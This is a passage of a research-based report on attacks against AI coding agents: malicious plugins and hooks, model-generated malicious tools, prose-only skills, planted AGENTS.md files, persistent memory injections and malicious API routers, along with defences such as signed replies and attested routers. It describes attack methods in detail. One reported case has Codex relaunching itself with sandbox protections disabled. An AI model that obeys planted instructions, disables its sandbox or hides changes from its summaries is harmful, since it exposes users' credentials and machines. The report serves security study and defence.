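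Success rates ranged from 52.5 percent on Claude Code to 92.5 percent on Hermes, and they also varied with the attacker's goal. Attacks that hijacked computing power or raised the attacker's privileges worked more than 93 percent of the time, averaged across the agents. Attacks that opened a channel for further commands worked 41.7 percent of the time, and those that tried to keep a permanent foothold worked 55.3 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates to restrictions on network access and files, so these ordinary limits did provide some protection.

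All of these figures measure how often the attack works once the victim has installed the plugin and received the update. The study did not measure how many people would install such a plugin or accept its updates, so the 77 percent figure does not estimate a user's overall chance of being attacked.

The underlying weakness is that the agents tie trust to a plugin's identity rather than its contents, so a new version inherits the approval the user gave the old one. Li and colleagues recommend that agents ask for approval of each changed hook. They calculate, from how their attack works rather than from an experiment, that this would reduce its success rate to zero. The calculation assumes that the user would refuse, but a developer who sees such requests every week may get used to accepting them.

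Three methods of scanning files together missed 47.5 percent of the malicious plugins in a test by Li and colleagues. The researchers prepared 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones and removed labels that would have revealed which were which. Microsoft Defender, a general antivirus program, caught none of the malicious plugins. Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, caught 19 with five general rules. A set of eight rules that the researchers wrote specifically for hooks caught 20. All three together caught only 21, so the two sets of rules mostly found the same plugins. The test did not include commercial scanners built for agents, or any method that runs a plugin and watches what it does.

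### Malicious tools written by a model

The publisher of postmark-mcp made it by adding a line to an existing program. Hu and colleagues studied whether an attacker could use a coding model to produce malicious tools in large numbers. Their system, MalTool, prompts the model for a tool with a particular harmful behaviour, then passes the result to a separate program, the verifier.

The verifier runs the tool in a controlled environment with fake files, passwords and servers, and checks whether the harm happens. If the tool is supposed to steal a file, for example, the verifier checks that the complete file arrives at a test server. It also rejects tools that are too similar to earlier ones, since a scanner that detected one could detect the others. To measure the similarity of two programs, it breaks each into fragments, such as a condition together with everything inside it, and ignores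 variable names. It then counts how often each fragment occurs in each program and divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. A fragment that occurs three times in one program and once in the other adds 1 to the numerator and 3 to the denominator.

Two programs with no fragments in common score 0, and two with identical structure score 1. The verifier rejects a tool that scores above 0.7 against any accepted tool with the same behaviour, and the model then tries again.

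Hu and colleagues chose 13 behaviours and sorted them by the three properties that computer security traditionally aims to protect.

| Property under attack | What the malicious tools do |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Send the tool's inputs to an outside server, or save them locally for later theft; send out stored files; search for credentials; misuse the credentials they find |
| Integrity | Add false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base; delete files; delete database records; download a program from the attacker |
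| Availability | Tie up the main processor; tie up the graphics processors; delay the tool's reply; encrypt files |

The first experiments used three open-weight models whose refusal training had been weakened or removed. Without the verifier, the share of attempts that produced a working tool ranged from 2 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the behaviour. With the verifier, the share was always 100 percent, but the system keeps trying until a tool passes, so the cost per tool is more informative. Commercial models with their safety training intact, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced working malicious tools for an average of 1.3 to 3.3 cents each.

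The researchers made 1,300 tools that had only harmful functions. They also collected 10,573 real tools from public catalogues and inserted malicious functions into 5,727 of them. The modified tools kept their advertised features, as postmark-mcp did, but also carried out the harmful action whenever an agent called them. The researchers used the other 4,846 real tools as harmless examples.

Hu and colleagues then tried the malware service VirusTotal, the code checkers Bandit and Semgrep, and scanners that Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group had built for agent tools. These methods missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms. Stricter rules could catch more attacks, but they would also raise more false alarms.

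Malicious tools are hard to distinguish from useful ones partly because both do many of the same things. Even a harmless email server has to read an access key and send data to an outside service. Li and colleagues may have recorded no false alarms because their 40 harmless plugins were artificial, low-risk examples, whereas Hu and colleagues used thousands of tools that people had published for real use.

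### Why refusal training does not stop this code

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training adjusts the weights to change how a model responds to what it reads, so it has no effect on a program the model never reads.

With postmark-mcp, the model asked the server to send a legitimate email, so the request contained nothing to refuse. The fake exchange servers began their attack before the model had requested anything, and in the hook attacks, the scaffolding ran the command without a request from the model. A second model that reviews an agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, would have much the same problem if it saw only the requested email and not the server's code.

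Li and colleagues tried to measure how much an attack's success changes when it relies on the model to request the harmful action. They took 50 attacks that other researchers had written as misleading tool descriptions and built two versions of each for Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one version, a hook carried out the harmful action directly. In the other, a hook only added the misleading text to the model's input, and the attack worked if the model then requested the action. The direct version succeeded in 46 of 50 cases (92 percent) and the text version in 28 (56 percent).

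They attribute this gap to the model's role in the second version, but that explains only part of it. In 12 of the 22 failures, the hook never started, so the model had no misleading text to resist. When the hook did start, the attack succeeded in 28 of 38 cases. At least for this model, the chance to refuse gave rather weak protection even against attacks that depended on the model, such as harmful written instructions in a plugin.

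Switching models had little effect on the success rates of the main hook attacks on some agents. The rates were identical for every model tested on Codex, and their standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points on OpenClaw and 2.5 on Claude Code. They varied more on the other four agents, by up to 9.6 points. Li and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in how often the models used tools, since some hooks fire only when a model uses a tool.

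A model can still help if someone asks it to read the code, as Claude did with the malicious LiteLLM release. An agent told to read the postmark-mcp update before installing it might well have questioned a stranger's address in an email function. But the user would have to ask for this review before first running the code and again before every update. Reading the code would also reveal less about servers like those Apiiro found, which downloaded their malware only after they started.

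## Can a backdoor be written as instructions rather than code?

An attacker can supply text alone, without a malicious program or hook. The agent then has to read the text, follow it and write the harmful commands itself.

Ordinary programs mostly keep instructions apart from data. A text editor can open a file of commands without running them, because it only displays the text. An agent doesn't have this separation, because skills, project instruction files and tool descriptions reach the model in the same input as the user's request. If a skill contains an instruction to send a report to a certain address after each task, the model can write a script that does so, and the scaffolding will run it.

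Developers want agents to follow instruction files, so that a team can write "run the tests before every release" and expect the agent to obey. Codex and several other agents read a file named AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* that Codex loads these files before it starts work, keeps them for the whole session and treats them as trusted.

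### Skills that contain no malicious code

*Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu et al., May 2026) compared three versions of a skill that steals credentials. One included the code for the theft, another explicit commands, and the third described the theft in prose as a routine reporting procedure. Security scanners stopped the first two but passed the prose version. The model MiniMax-M2.7, running in Claude Code, then read the prose, wrote the missing script and sent out the machine's credentials.

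For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 12 skills that presented harmful actions as compliance or maintenance rules. Six led the agent to send out secrets, and six led it to fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it. They paired each skill with 50 ordinary tasks and tested three models in three agents, inside isolated containers. They counted a theft only if the test server received the exact secrets, and a fetched-program attack only if the program ran.

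In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of theft tests that succeeded. The second is the percentage of tests in which the attacker's program ran.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0 / 39.7 | 43.7 / 5.3 | 77.7 / 46.7 |
| GLM-5 | 56.7 / 52.3 | 37.7 / 2.7 | 63.0 / 22.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 28.0 / 67.3 | 42.0 / 64.3 | 38.0 / 61.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that capable models with more safety training are easier to deceive this way, because that training also teaches them to respect rules. Three models are weak evidence for this, and only the theft results fit it. GPT-5.4 mini leaked secrets most often, but MiniMax-M2.7 ran the attacker's program about twice as often as either of the other two.

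Judging from the logs, an attack may fail either because a model understands the text too poorly to carry it out or because it understands the text well enough to recognise the danger. MiniMax-M2.7 often connected to the attacker's server but sent only harmless details, such as the name of the operating system. It may have failed to work out which data the vague wording meant, although the researchers think safety training could also have contributed. In another case, a model recognised a disguised request to download and run unknown code, and it stopped.

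Neither of the two scanners in the study flagged any of the 12 skills. SkillScan looks for suspicious patterns in scripts and written instructions, while LLM Guard uses classifiers to look for things like exposed passwords and attempts to override a model's rules. The same scanners caught between 62 and 99.8 percent of skills from two earlier kinds of attack, which did include code. Liu and colleagues recommend having a separate model judge what a skill would lead an agent to do, but did not test this. Their result therefore shows a weakness of these two scanners, and a capable reviewer might do much better. The experiment also started with the skill already installed, so its percentages don't account for the difficulty of getting someone to install it.

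### Planted instructions and passing injections

Prompt injection usually occurs when an agent happens to read something an attacker wrote. In July 2026, someone filed a bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project that looked ordinary on GitHub, but its raw text contained a comment that GitHub doesn't display. Nakibly and Babo (2026) found in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the comment addressed the project's own agent for spotting duplicate reports and told it to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

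An injection like this normally affects only the task in which an agent reads it, but the text remains for the next agent to read. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in GitHub issues and pull requests. In November, 34 of them were still online and intact, including some in reports that maintainers had already closed.

A planted instruction sits somewhere the agent reads repeatedly, such as a project instruction file, an installed skill or the agent's saved memory. The attacker has to get it there only once. Later sessions can then load it even if the user never reopens the original source.

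An injection that an agent reads once can also plant an instruction that persists into later sessions. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, hid a rule in documents and asked agents questions about the documents that were unrelated to the rule. The rule was worded as a user's request to remember it. For example, if the user asked for a new calendar event in a later session, the agent would also invite an account the attacker controlled.

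Claude Code, running DeepSeek and Qwen models, saved the rule in 66.9 percent of tests, and the stored rule caused a leak in 81.7 percent of tests in later sessions. With the same models, OpenClaw's rates were 73.7 and 55.5 percent. Multiplying the two rates for each model and averaging the results puts the whole attack's success rate at roughly 55 percent on Claude Code and 42 percent on OpenClaw.

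Planting the rule did not always cause leaks more often than an immediate attack did. The leak rate in the original session averaged about 32 percent on Claude Code and 61 percent on OpenClaw. The gap between original and later sessions was greatest for Qwen3-Max on Claude Code, which leaked data in 6.4 percent of the original sessions and 70 percent of the later ones. Testing only the original session would have made that combination look fairly safe. Huang and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the agent's instructions, which often stopped the agent from saving the rule but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

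Attackers can also plant instructions through the software supply chain. In July 2025, an attacker got a prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error kept the prompt from running. Malicious packages in the TrapDoor campaign of May 2026 stole credentials and also planted instruction files for coding agents, which gave the attackers a second way to act on the same machine. Context7 supplies agents with programming documentation through an MCP server. A flaw disclosed in March 2026 let outsiders attach instructions that the server passed along with the documentation, so an attacker would need neither a malicious package nor malicious code in the server.

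Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA demonstrated in April 2026 how a compromised dependency could plant malicious instructions for Codex. Their package checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the programs the agent worked on and to leave the change out of its summaries. OpenAI replied that this added little risk, because a compromised dependency can already cause harm directly. That is true on the machine where the package is installed, since the attacker is already running code there. But the instruction file can remain after the developer removes the package, and the agent may write the attacker's changes into software that other people use.

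The text can even be in a file written for people. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on people who ask an agent to check an outside library for security problems. According to The Hacker News (2026), the library's README recommended running a security script. The agent treated the script as part of its task, and the script launched the attacker's program without an approval prompt. Claude Code warns users about folders that contain certain configuration files, but a README does not trigger that warning.

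### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports a planted instruction on a customer's computer. The company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says its software stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package, before any code ran. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

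The widely reported success rate comes from tests that Forever ran afterwards. Forever put the attacker's file, unchanged, in an isolated virtual machine and started Codex in the same folder. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90 percent of attempts. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and that Forever ran the real package only once.

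In the tests, Codex first added what looked like a project MCP server to its own settings. The command that started this server installed the malicious package. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex normally runs in a sandbox without network access, which should have blocked the download. But Codex launched a second copy of itself with those protections disabled. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) quotes Forever as saying that the model wrote the option that disabled them, while David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, says the instruction to use it was in the file. The settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

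Forever also built a web page that saved an AGENTS.md file to a visitor's Downloads folder, to show one way the file could have arrived. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking first, though they showed a download notice, while Brave asked for approval. This route is possible, but there is no evidence that the attacker used it on Forever's customer. The user would still have to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders. Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

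The customer's file was aimed at Codex, so Forever wrote a different one for Claude Code. It presented a settings change as setup for the company's internal gateway, but the change sent the agent's requests and the user's login token to a server Forever controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the attempts, and in about a fifth, Forever also got it to run code in the same session. Forever found Claude much harder to fool than Codex, but the two attacks were too different to rank the products by these percentages.

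Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents worked as designed, which seems too generous to the companies. Claude Code normally asks a person before making a change like the one Forever tried, and KIberblick credits that step with stopping about half of the attempts. An agent could also refuse to let any project file change settings for the whole computer.

### Is "backdoor" the right word?

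Like a conventional backdoor, planted instructions are hidden to cause effects the user never agreed to. Anyone who opens the file can read them, but few people will. The file in the customer's Downloads folder was 13 kilobytes, with the harmful part near the end. Markovic reports that agents refused a short request to install the package, so the file's length and dull tone helped the instructions get past the model as well as the reader.

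A bigger difference is that the effect of written instructions depends on the software and model that read them. The startup file in the LiteLLM attacks ran whenever Python started. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues tried to get GLM-5 to run an outside program, they succeeded in 52.3 percent of tests on OpenClaw and 2.7 percent on Claude Code. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that the agent reading a malicious skill mattered more than the model that had written it. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) found that the user's request mattered too. Instructions planted in a project worked most often, and the agent raised the fewest alerts, when the user asked it to run the project's tests.

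Models running in identical software vary widely in how often they follow a malicious skill file. In *Poisoned Skills*, Manjusha and Emani (2026) gave seven open-weight models a skill file designed to make them answer forbidden questions. On average, the models answered 0.5 percent of the questions with a harmless file and 44.8 percent with the poisoned one. Rates with the poisoned file ranged from 13.7 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68.9 percent for a Gemma 4 model. The agent only answered questions and had no tools, so the study measures whether a skill file can override a model's refusals, not whether it can take over a computer.

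Small changes in wording can also affect whether a planted instruction works. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite skills that had failed to make Claude Code run an outside program. In the best round, the new versions worked on GLM-5 in 31.7 percent of tests, but two rounds later the rate had fallen to 5 percent. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the text alone what a planted instruction will do, and an investigator learns little from running it once and seeing nothing.

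Unreliability matters less to an attacker when the instruction is planted in a file, because the file can be read in many sessions. If it worked in a fifth of sessions and sessions were independent, the chance that it worked at least once in ten sessions would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The true figure could be much lower because real sessions are not independent, and a model that refuses a file once may well refuse it again.

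"Backdoor" is a fair word for planted text that gives an attacker a lasting way in, but it does not fit a passing injection. The Downloads attack also shows how one kind can turn into another. Once Codex had changed its settings, the scaffolding would run the attacker's command at each start without consulting the model, which is a conventional backdoor. (Chat templates, which format a model's input, can also add hidden instructions, but ordinary code decides when they appear.)

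### Do stronger models refuse?

Planted text works only when a model obeys it, so better models might solve the problem. Nakibly and Babo tested this by replaying their 43 GitHub attacks on five recent models with simulated tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in 8 of the 43 cases (19 percent). Projects often choose small, fast models for agents that read every new bug report, so the agents most exposed to planted text may also be the most likely to obey it.

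Refusing can stop the attack but also leave the legitimate job undone. Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and Sonnet 5.5 gave none in 16. Sonnet did better in 24 cases, where it pointed out the injection. Removing the hidden comments before the model saw them stopped every attack, but this would also remove the hidden notes that some projects use to coordinate their own agents.

Resistance to memory poisoning varies even more among models. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) reports that attacks on agents without added defences succeeded 2 percent of the time with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current models, so size alone does not explain the difference. Haiku's caution also kept out honest content. It saved only three of eight legitimate payout accounts found in outside documents, and GPT-6 Luna saved none.

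These results suggest that some current models resist many plainly worded attacks, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who adapt. Nakibly and Babo replayed fixed texts and took one response from each model. The texts came from bug reports and pull requests, which an agent has less reason to obey than its own instruction file. In Forever's tests, which used instruction files, Codex followed the attacker's file more than 90 percent of the time.

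Some planted instructions contain nothing a model would obviously refuse. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that write their own skills from records of successful tasks. The attacker selects genuine successes in which a particular action was correct and adds notes crediting that action for the result. The agent then writes a skill that applies the action too broadly, including in situations where it does harm. The attack succeeded 95.71 percent of the time, although every record described a task done correctly. The researchers also tested two earlier attacks that put the harmful behaviour in the records themselves, and the agents' skill-writing systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts and fully absorbed only 3. However, SkillPoison requires an attacker who can choose which records the agent learns from and add notes to them, which is much harder than leaving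 a file in a Downloads folder.

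## What can a compromised service between the agent and the model do?

A compromised API router can change a model's reply after the model has written it. Unlike planted text, this attack doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

People use routers to switch between companies' models, to pay less, or to get models that providers don't sell in their region. Most agents support routers. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. A custom server made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those accepted the user's own key or a custom address.

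### Why encryption does not hide the traffic

Encryption on the web protects data between the two ends of a connection. An agent that uses a router has two connections, one from the agent to the router and one from the router to the provider. The router decrypts each request, determines where to send it, and encrypts it again for the second connection. Replies go through the same steps in reverse.

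The router's operator can read every prompt and reply as it passes between the two connections, including any passwords in them. An outsider on the network would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate to read them, but the operator doesn't have to, because the user entered the router's address in the agent's settings.

A router may also forward requests to another router. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, every router in such a chain can read and change the traffic, but the user normally knows about only the first.

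### One changed package name

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add support for dates in several formats. The model replies with a tool call that installs "cleandates", a well-known package. The router changes the name to "clean-dates", a package that the attacker has published on the same registry, and passes the reply to the agent. (Both package names are invented.)

The agent receives a correctly formed request to install a package, as the developer would expect. A rule that allows downloads only from PyPI doesn't help, since the attacker's package and the package it replaced are both on PyPI. The attacker's package then runs with whatever permissions the agent gives it, and it stays on the machine even after the developer stops using the router.

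The agent can't detect the change because it has only one copy of the reply, and nothing in that copy shows who wrote it. The router can also hide the change from the model. The agent's next request contains the whole conversation, including the altered tool call, but it passes through the router, which can restore the original name in both the tool call and the installer's output. The model then receives a record showing that the package it recommended installed without problems.

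Luo and colleagues tried this kind of change on a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's fix made text from users harmless before a page displayed it. The router replaced one function name in the fix so that the page would treat the text as already safe, which reopened a vulnerability that lets attackers run scripts in visitors' browsers. Claude Code applied the altered fix, which passed all the tests, and reported it as verified. This happened with all five models they tested.

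A larger test covered 60 combinations of a Django bug and a model. A hidden security check failed in 69.0 percent of runs with altered replies and 10.5 percent of runs with genuine ones. The public tests, which a developer would normally look at, passed in 51.7 percent of the altered runs and roughly 60 percent of the genuine ones. A developer who relied on those tests would have had little reason to suspect the router.

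### Malicious routers on the open market

These experiments used a router that the researchers controlled. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious routers already in use. They bought access to 28 paid routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they tested each router by registering an account, running a coding agent in a sandbox and executing every tool call that came back.

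One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Two of the nine did so only under certain conditions. One waited until it had handled 50 requests, and the other acted only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A tester who sent only 30 requests to the first would have found nothing wrong, so more than nine routers in the sample may inject code.

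The researchers had also planted login keys for Amazon's cloud that would alert them when used. For 17 of the routers, all of them free, someone used keys that had passed through them. In one further case, someone emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key had passed through a router. These results are harder to attribute to the routers themselves. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a close reading of the study, points out that any router in a chain could have leaked the key.

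The rate of 2.1 percent (nine out of 428) can't be generalized to all routers, because the researchers used what they could find in a market of anonymous sellers and free services, where trouble is most likely. They did not sample established providers with a known owner or the gateways that companies run for their own staff. The paid group also had only 28 routers. Even if those had been a random sample, one bad router would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 18 percent.

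In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose their routers differently. They tested 20 services with public prices that took credit cards or PayPal, and found no confirmed cases of injected code in 3,332 replies. This is consistent with the earlier result, because if 2.1 percent of such services were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent only single harmless requests with no real credentials and never ran the tool calls, so they could have missed a router that waits for a long session before it attacks. For that reason, they warn against pooling the two studies' rates.

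The researchers did find other problems. Four services returned tool calls when the request had turned tools off, although none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request, and account balances showed that at least one of them charged for the extra tokens. None of this proves bad intent, since a router may add its own text to each request, but customers couldn't tell what they were paying for.

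A router that seems safe can also expose its users by forwarding their requests to one that isn't. Liu, Shou and colleagues set up weakly protected routers on 20 domains, and other people's services sent about 2 billion tokens of traffic through them. The traffic included 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91 percent), the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the router could have run commands on those machines by making a simple change to a reply.

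### What coding agents do with an altered reply

The market study counted malicious routers but did not test how well agents' own safeguards handle them. Fu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful code, adding bugs, stealing private data and attacking the supply chain. They tried each call on three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting.

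To make the runs comparable, they recorded the model's replies during a normal session and played them back, altering one reply at a random point. They altered replies in four ways:

- They replaced the whole reply with the malicious tool call.
- They kept the genuine reply and added the malicious call to it.
- They added the call and had a model rewrite the explanation to match.
- They generated a new reply word by word, mixing the model's probabilities with and without the attacker's instruction, so that there was no visible join.

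Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked no malicious calls under any of the four methods, from the crudest to the most elaborate. The first tests used settings that approve everything automatically, but stricter settings didn't help either. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but it relies on instructions to the model to enforce this, and the router's tool call never went through the model. Other settings have a second model review risky actions, but those review requests passed through the same router.

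Fu and colleagues did not test the Claude Code setting in which a person approves each step, so their result doesn't show how often a careful developer would catch the change. They also counted only whether the agent refused the call, not how much damage a good sandbox would have prevented. But the users of the 401 sessions above were not approving steps, and they would have had few other warnings, because altering the replies reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

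The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code. An allowlist, which permits only listed websites and packages, stopped 31 to 44 percent of the malicious calls. A separate reviewing model, which they reached directly instead of through the router, stopped 39 to 64 percent. Both also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30 to 44 percent of the calls the allowlist blocked and 9 to 53 percent of those the reviewing model blocked.

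Edits to existing files never triggered the review, so a change like the one in the Django example would have passed. The arrangement is also odd because a user who can reach a provider directly for the reviews could send the agent's own requests there too, unless that would cost too much.

### An agent that came with its own router

Users chose the router in all these cases, but not in the Apex campaign, the fake start-up programme whose copied coding agent sent model requests to the attackers. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reported in October that the campaign's operators offered investment to cryptocurrency developers and told them to run the agent as part of a background check. The operators also appeared at a large industry conference in Singapore. They advertised the agent as an adviser running on Claude and Gemini, so users had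 reason to expect it to contact an outside model service.

Besides redirecting traffic, the attackers used the packages to install password stealers and backdoors on Windows and Mac computers. A second tool in the attack posed as a security scanner and produced made-up findings. An earlier package from the same operation had entered a public database of malicious software in August. OSV's *MAL-2026-12314* (2026) records that the package asked Mac users for an administrator password during installation and ran a script from the attackers' server.

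The attackers' server could read the agent's requests and change the model's replies. The attackers hardly needed to, because their other malware was already running on the same machines, but on a developer's computer, traffic to an AI service is less likely to stand out than an unfamiliar program.

Attackers can also take over an honest router, as the LiteLLM compromises showed, so a router's good reputation is only partial protection.

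### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to connect directly to the provider, but users then lose the router's lower prices and choice of models. The table compares the options for people who keep using a router. *The Cost of Proxies* reports the drawbacks of the first three options, based on tests by Liu, Shou and colleagues. Luo and colleagues report those of signatures, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports those of attested hardware.

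| Remedy | What it proves | What the user still trusts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check on the user's machine | The command follows the user's rules | Every website, package and program the rules allow | False alarms on 1 percent of harmless calls |
| Anomaly screening | The tool call resembles normal ones | A router whose changes look ordinary | False alarms on 6.7 percent of harmless calls |
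| Log of replies | What the agent received | The router, until someone investigates | About 1.26 kilobytes per entry |
| Provider's signature | The tool call left the provider in this form | The provider, its model and the way the user got the key | About 3 milliseconds per call, plus the provider's cooperation |
| Router in attested hardware | Which program handled the traffic | The hardware platform, the review of that program and the provider | About 6 milliseconds for a small request, plus the operator's cooperation |

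#### Checks on the user's machine

In Liu, Shou and colleagues' test, the policy check blocked every altered command and package name, but then failed every time against an attacker who used an allowed website or a program already on the machine. The allowlist in Fu and colleagues' study blocked a far smaller share of attacks on its first try because many of the 400 attacks, such as adding a small bug to a file, didn't involve a forbidden website or package. In the "clean-dates" example, a list of approved packages would work, but somebody would have to approve each new package and spell its name correctly.

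Anomaly screening caught 89 percent of altered tool calls, but far fewer when the attacker knew about the screening. Luo and colleagues found weaker results for code. Their best detector caught 30 percent of altered answers to programming exercises and 9 percent of altered Django fixes when false alarms were held to 5 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent per call, a session with 200 tool calls would produce about 13 false alarms.

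A log can help a company find out which machines installed "clean-dates", but it doesn't stop the attack. It records the reply after the router has handled it, so an investigator would also need the provider's record to show that the router changed the name.

All three examine replies, so none of them protects a password in a request. The router has already read the password by the time the reply comes back.

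#### Signed replies

A provider could sign its replies so that any change becomes visible, much as mail servers sign email. One difficulty is that honest routers often rearrange a reply, for instance by changing the order of its fields, and this would break a signature on the exact text. Luo and colleagues' system, sign-c, therefore signs only the parts that determine what the agent does. For each reply, the provider's side computes

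b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s identifies the session and t the turn, which prevents a router from reusing an old signed reply. The request is q, and c is the list of tool calls with the model's reason for stopping. The function κ puts each into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and H is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if its input does. The provider signs b with a private key. A small program on the user's machine recomputes b from what arrived and checks it against the signature. The name "clean-dates" produces a different fingerprint from "cleandates", so the program discards the tool call before the agent can act on it.

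A router could remove the signature. To guard against this, the program has to know in advance that replies from this provider are signed, and it must get the provider's public key through a channel the router doesn't control.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones. The added time was 0.0167 percent of the median wait for the model. But the tests covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, and many routers also translate replies from one company's format to another's. The signature doesn't cover the model's prose, and the router can still read everything unless the user turns on a separate encryption layer. A valid signature also doesn't mean that a tool call is safe, because if a prompt injection causes the model to make a harmful call, the provider will sign it. According to *The Cost of Proxies*, no provider signed its replies in this way as of April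 2026.

#### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues wanted a remedy that works without the providers' help. Their router, AEGIS, handles readable data only inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. In a process called attestation, the hardware platform, in this case Amazon's cloud, computes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs a statement containing it.

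The router's operator publishes the program's source code. The user, or the user's coding agent, reviews the code, builds it and notes the fingerprint. At the start of each session, a small program on the user's machine requests a signed statement from the enclave and checks that the fingerprint matches and that the statement belongs to this connection. It sends the user's request only if both checks pass. The enclave forwards the data unchanged, and only to providers on a list built into the published code. The operator can still handle accounts and billing, but can no longer read the password or change the package name.

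AEGIS blocked all four types of attack from the market study, including credential theft, which signatures alone don't prevent. It adds about 6 milliseconds of delay, but only 2 of those come from the enclave, because an ordinary router adds some delay too. A very large, 4-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer.

The protection depends on someone reading the code properly. To make this practical, Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles readable data to 851 lines. When they planted ten flaws in it, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and other researchers have used these to reconstruct some text.

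Attestation shows which program ran, but not necessarily which model answered. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) addresses this with a list of permitted routes that the user sends with the request. A user might require provider A and allow provider B only if A times out. After the reply, the enclave signs a record of the providers it tried, the reported usage and the expected charge. If the record shows that the router went straight to B, the user's software rejects the result. The software added less than half a millisecond to 95 percent of requests in controlled tests, but the hardware prototype had completed only 30 live requests.

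A dishonest operator has no reason to offer attestation, so it helps only users who refuse routers without it. Attestation would not have helped the people who installed the Apex agent, because the attackers wrote the software that controlled where requests were sent.

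## Can the code that runs a model change its behaviour without changing the weights?

A developer who distrusts routers can download an open-weight model, check that its hash matches the one the publisher lists, and run it on their own machine. A match shows that they have the file the publisher released. But the model's answers also depend on the code that loads the file, formats the input, does the arithmetic and handles requests. An attacker who changes any of this code can change what the model does without changing the weights.

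### Opening the file

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving an object to a file, and PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, has long used it to save models. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when a program loads the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that these instructions can fetch functions installed on the machine, call them with inputs stored in the file, and alter objects outside the model.

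A malicious model file can fetch the function that runs system commands instead of, for example, the one that creates a grid of numbers. The command runs while the model is loading, with the permissions of the program that opened the file. It could steal passwords. It could also alter the inference engine in memory so that correctly loaded weights give different answers. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists eight common ways of saving a model that let an attacker insert such code, including PyTorch's standard one.

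A safetensors file, unlike a pickle file, contains no instructions for the loader to execute. It contains the name, number type and dimensions of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format does not restrict how those weights make the model behave, so a safetensors file can hold a weight backdoor as easily as a pickle file can.

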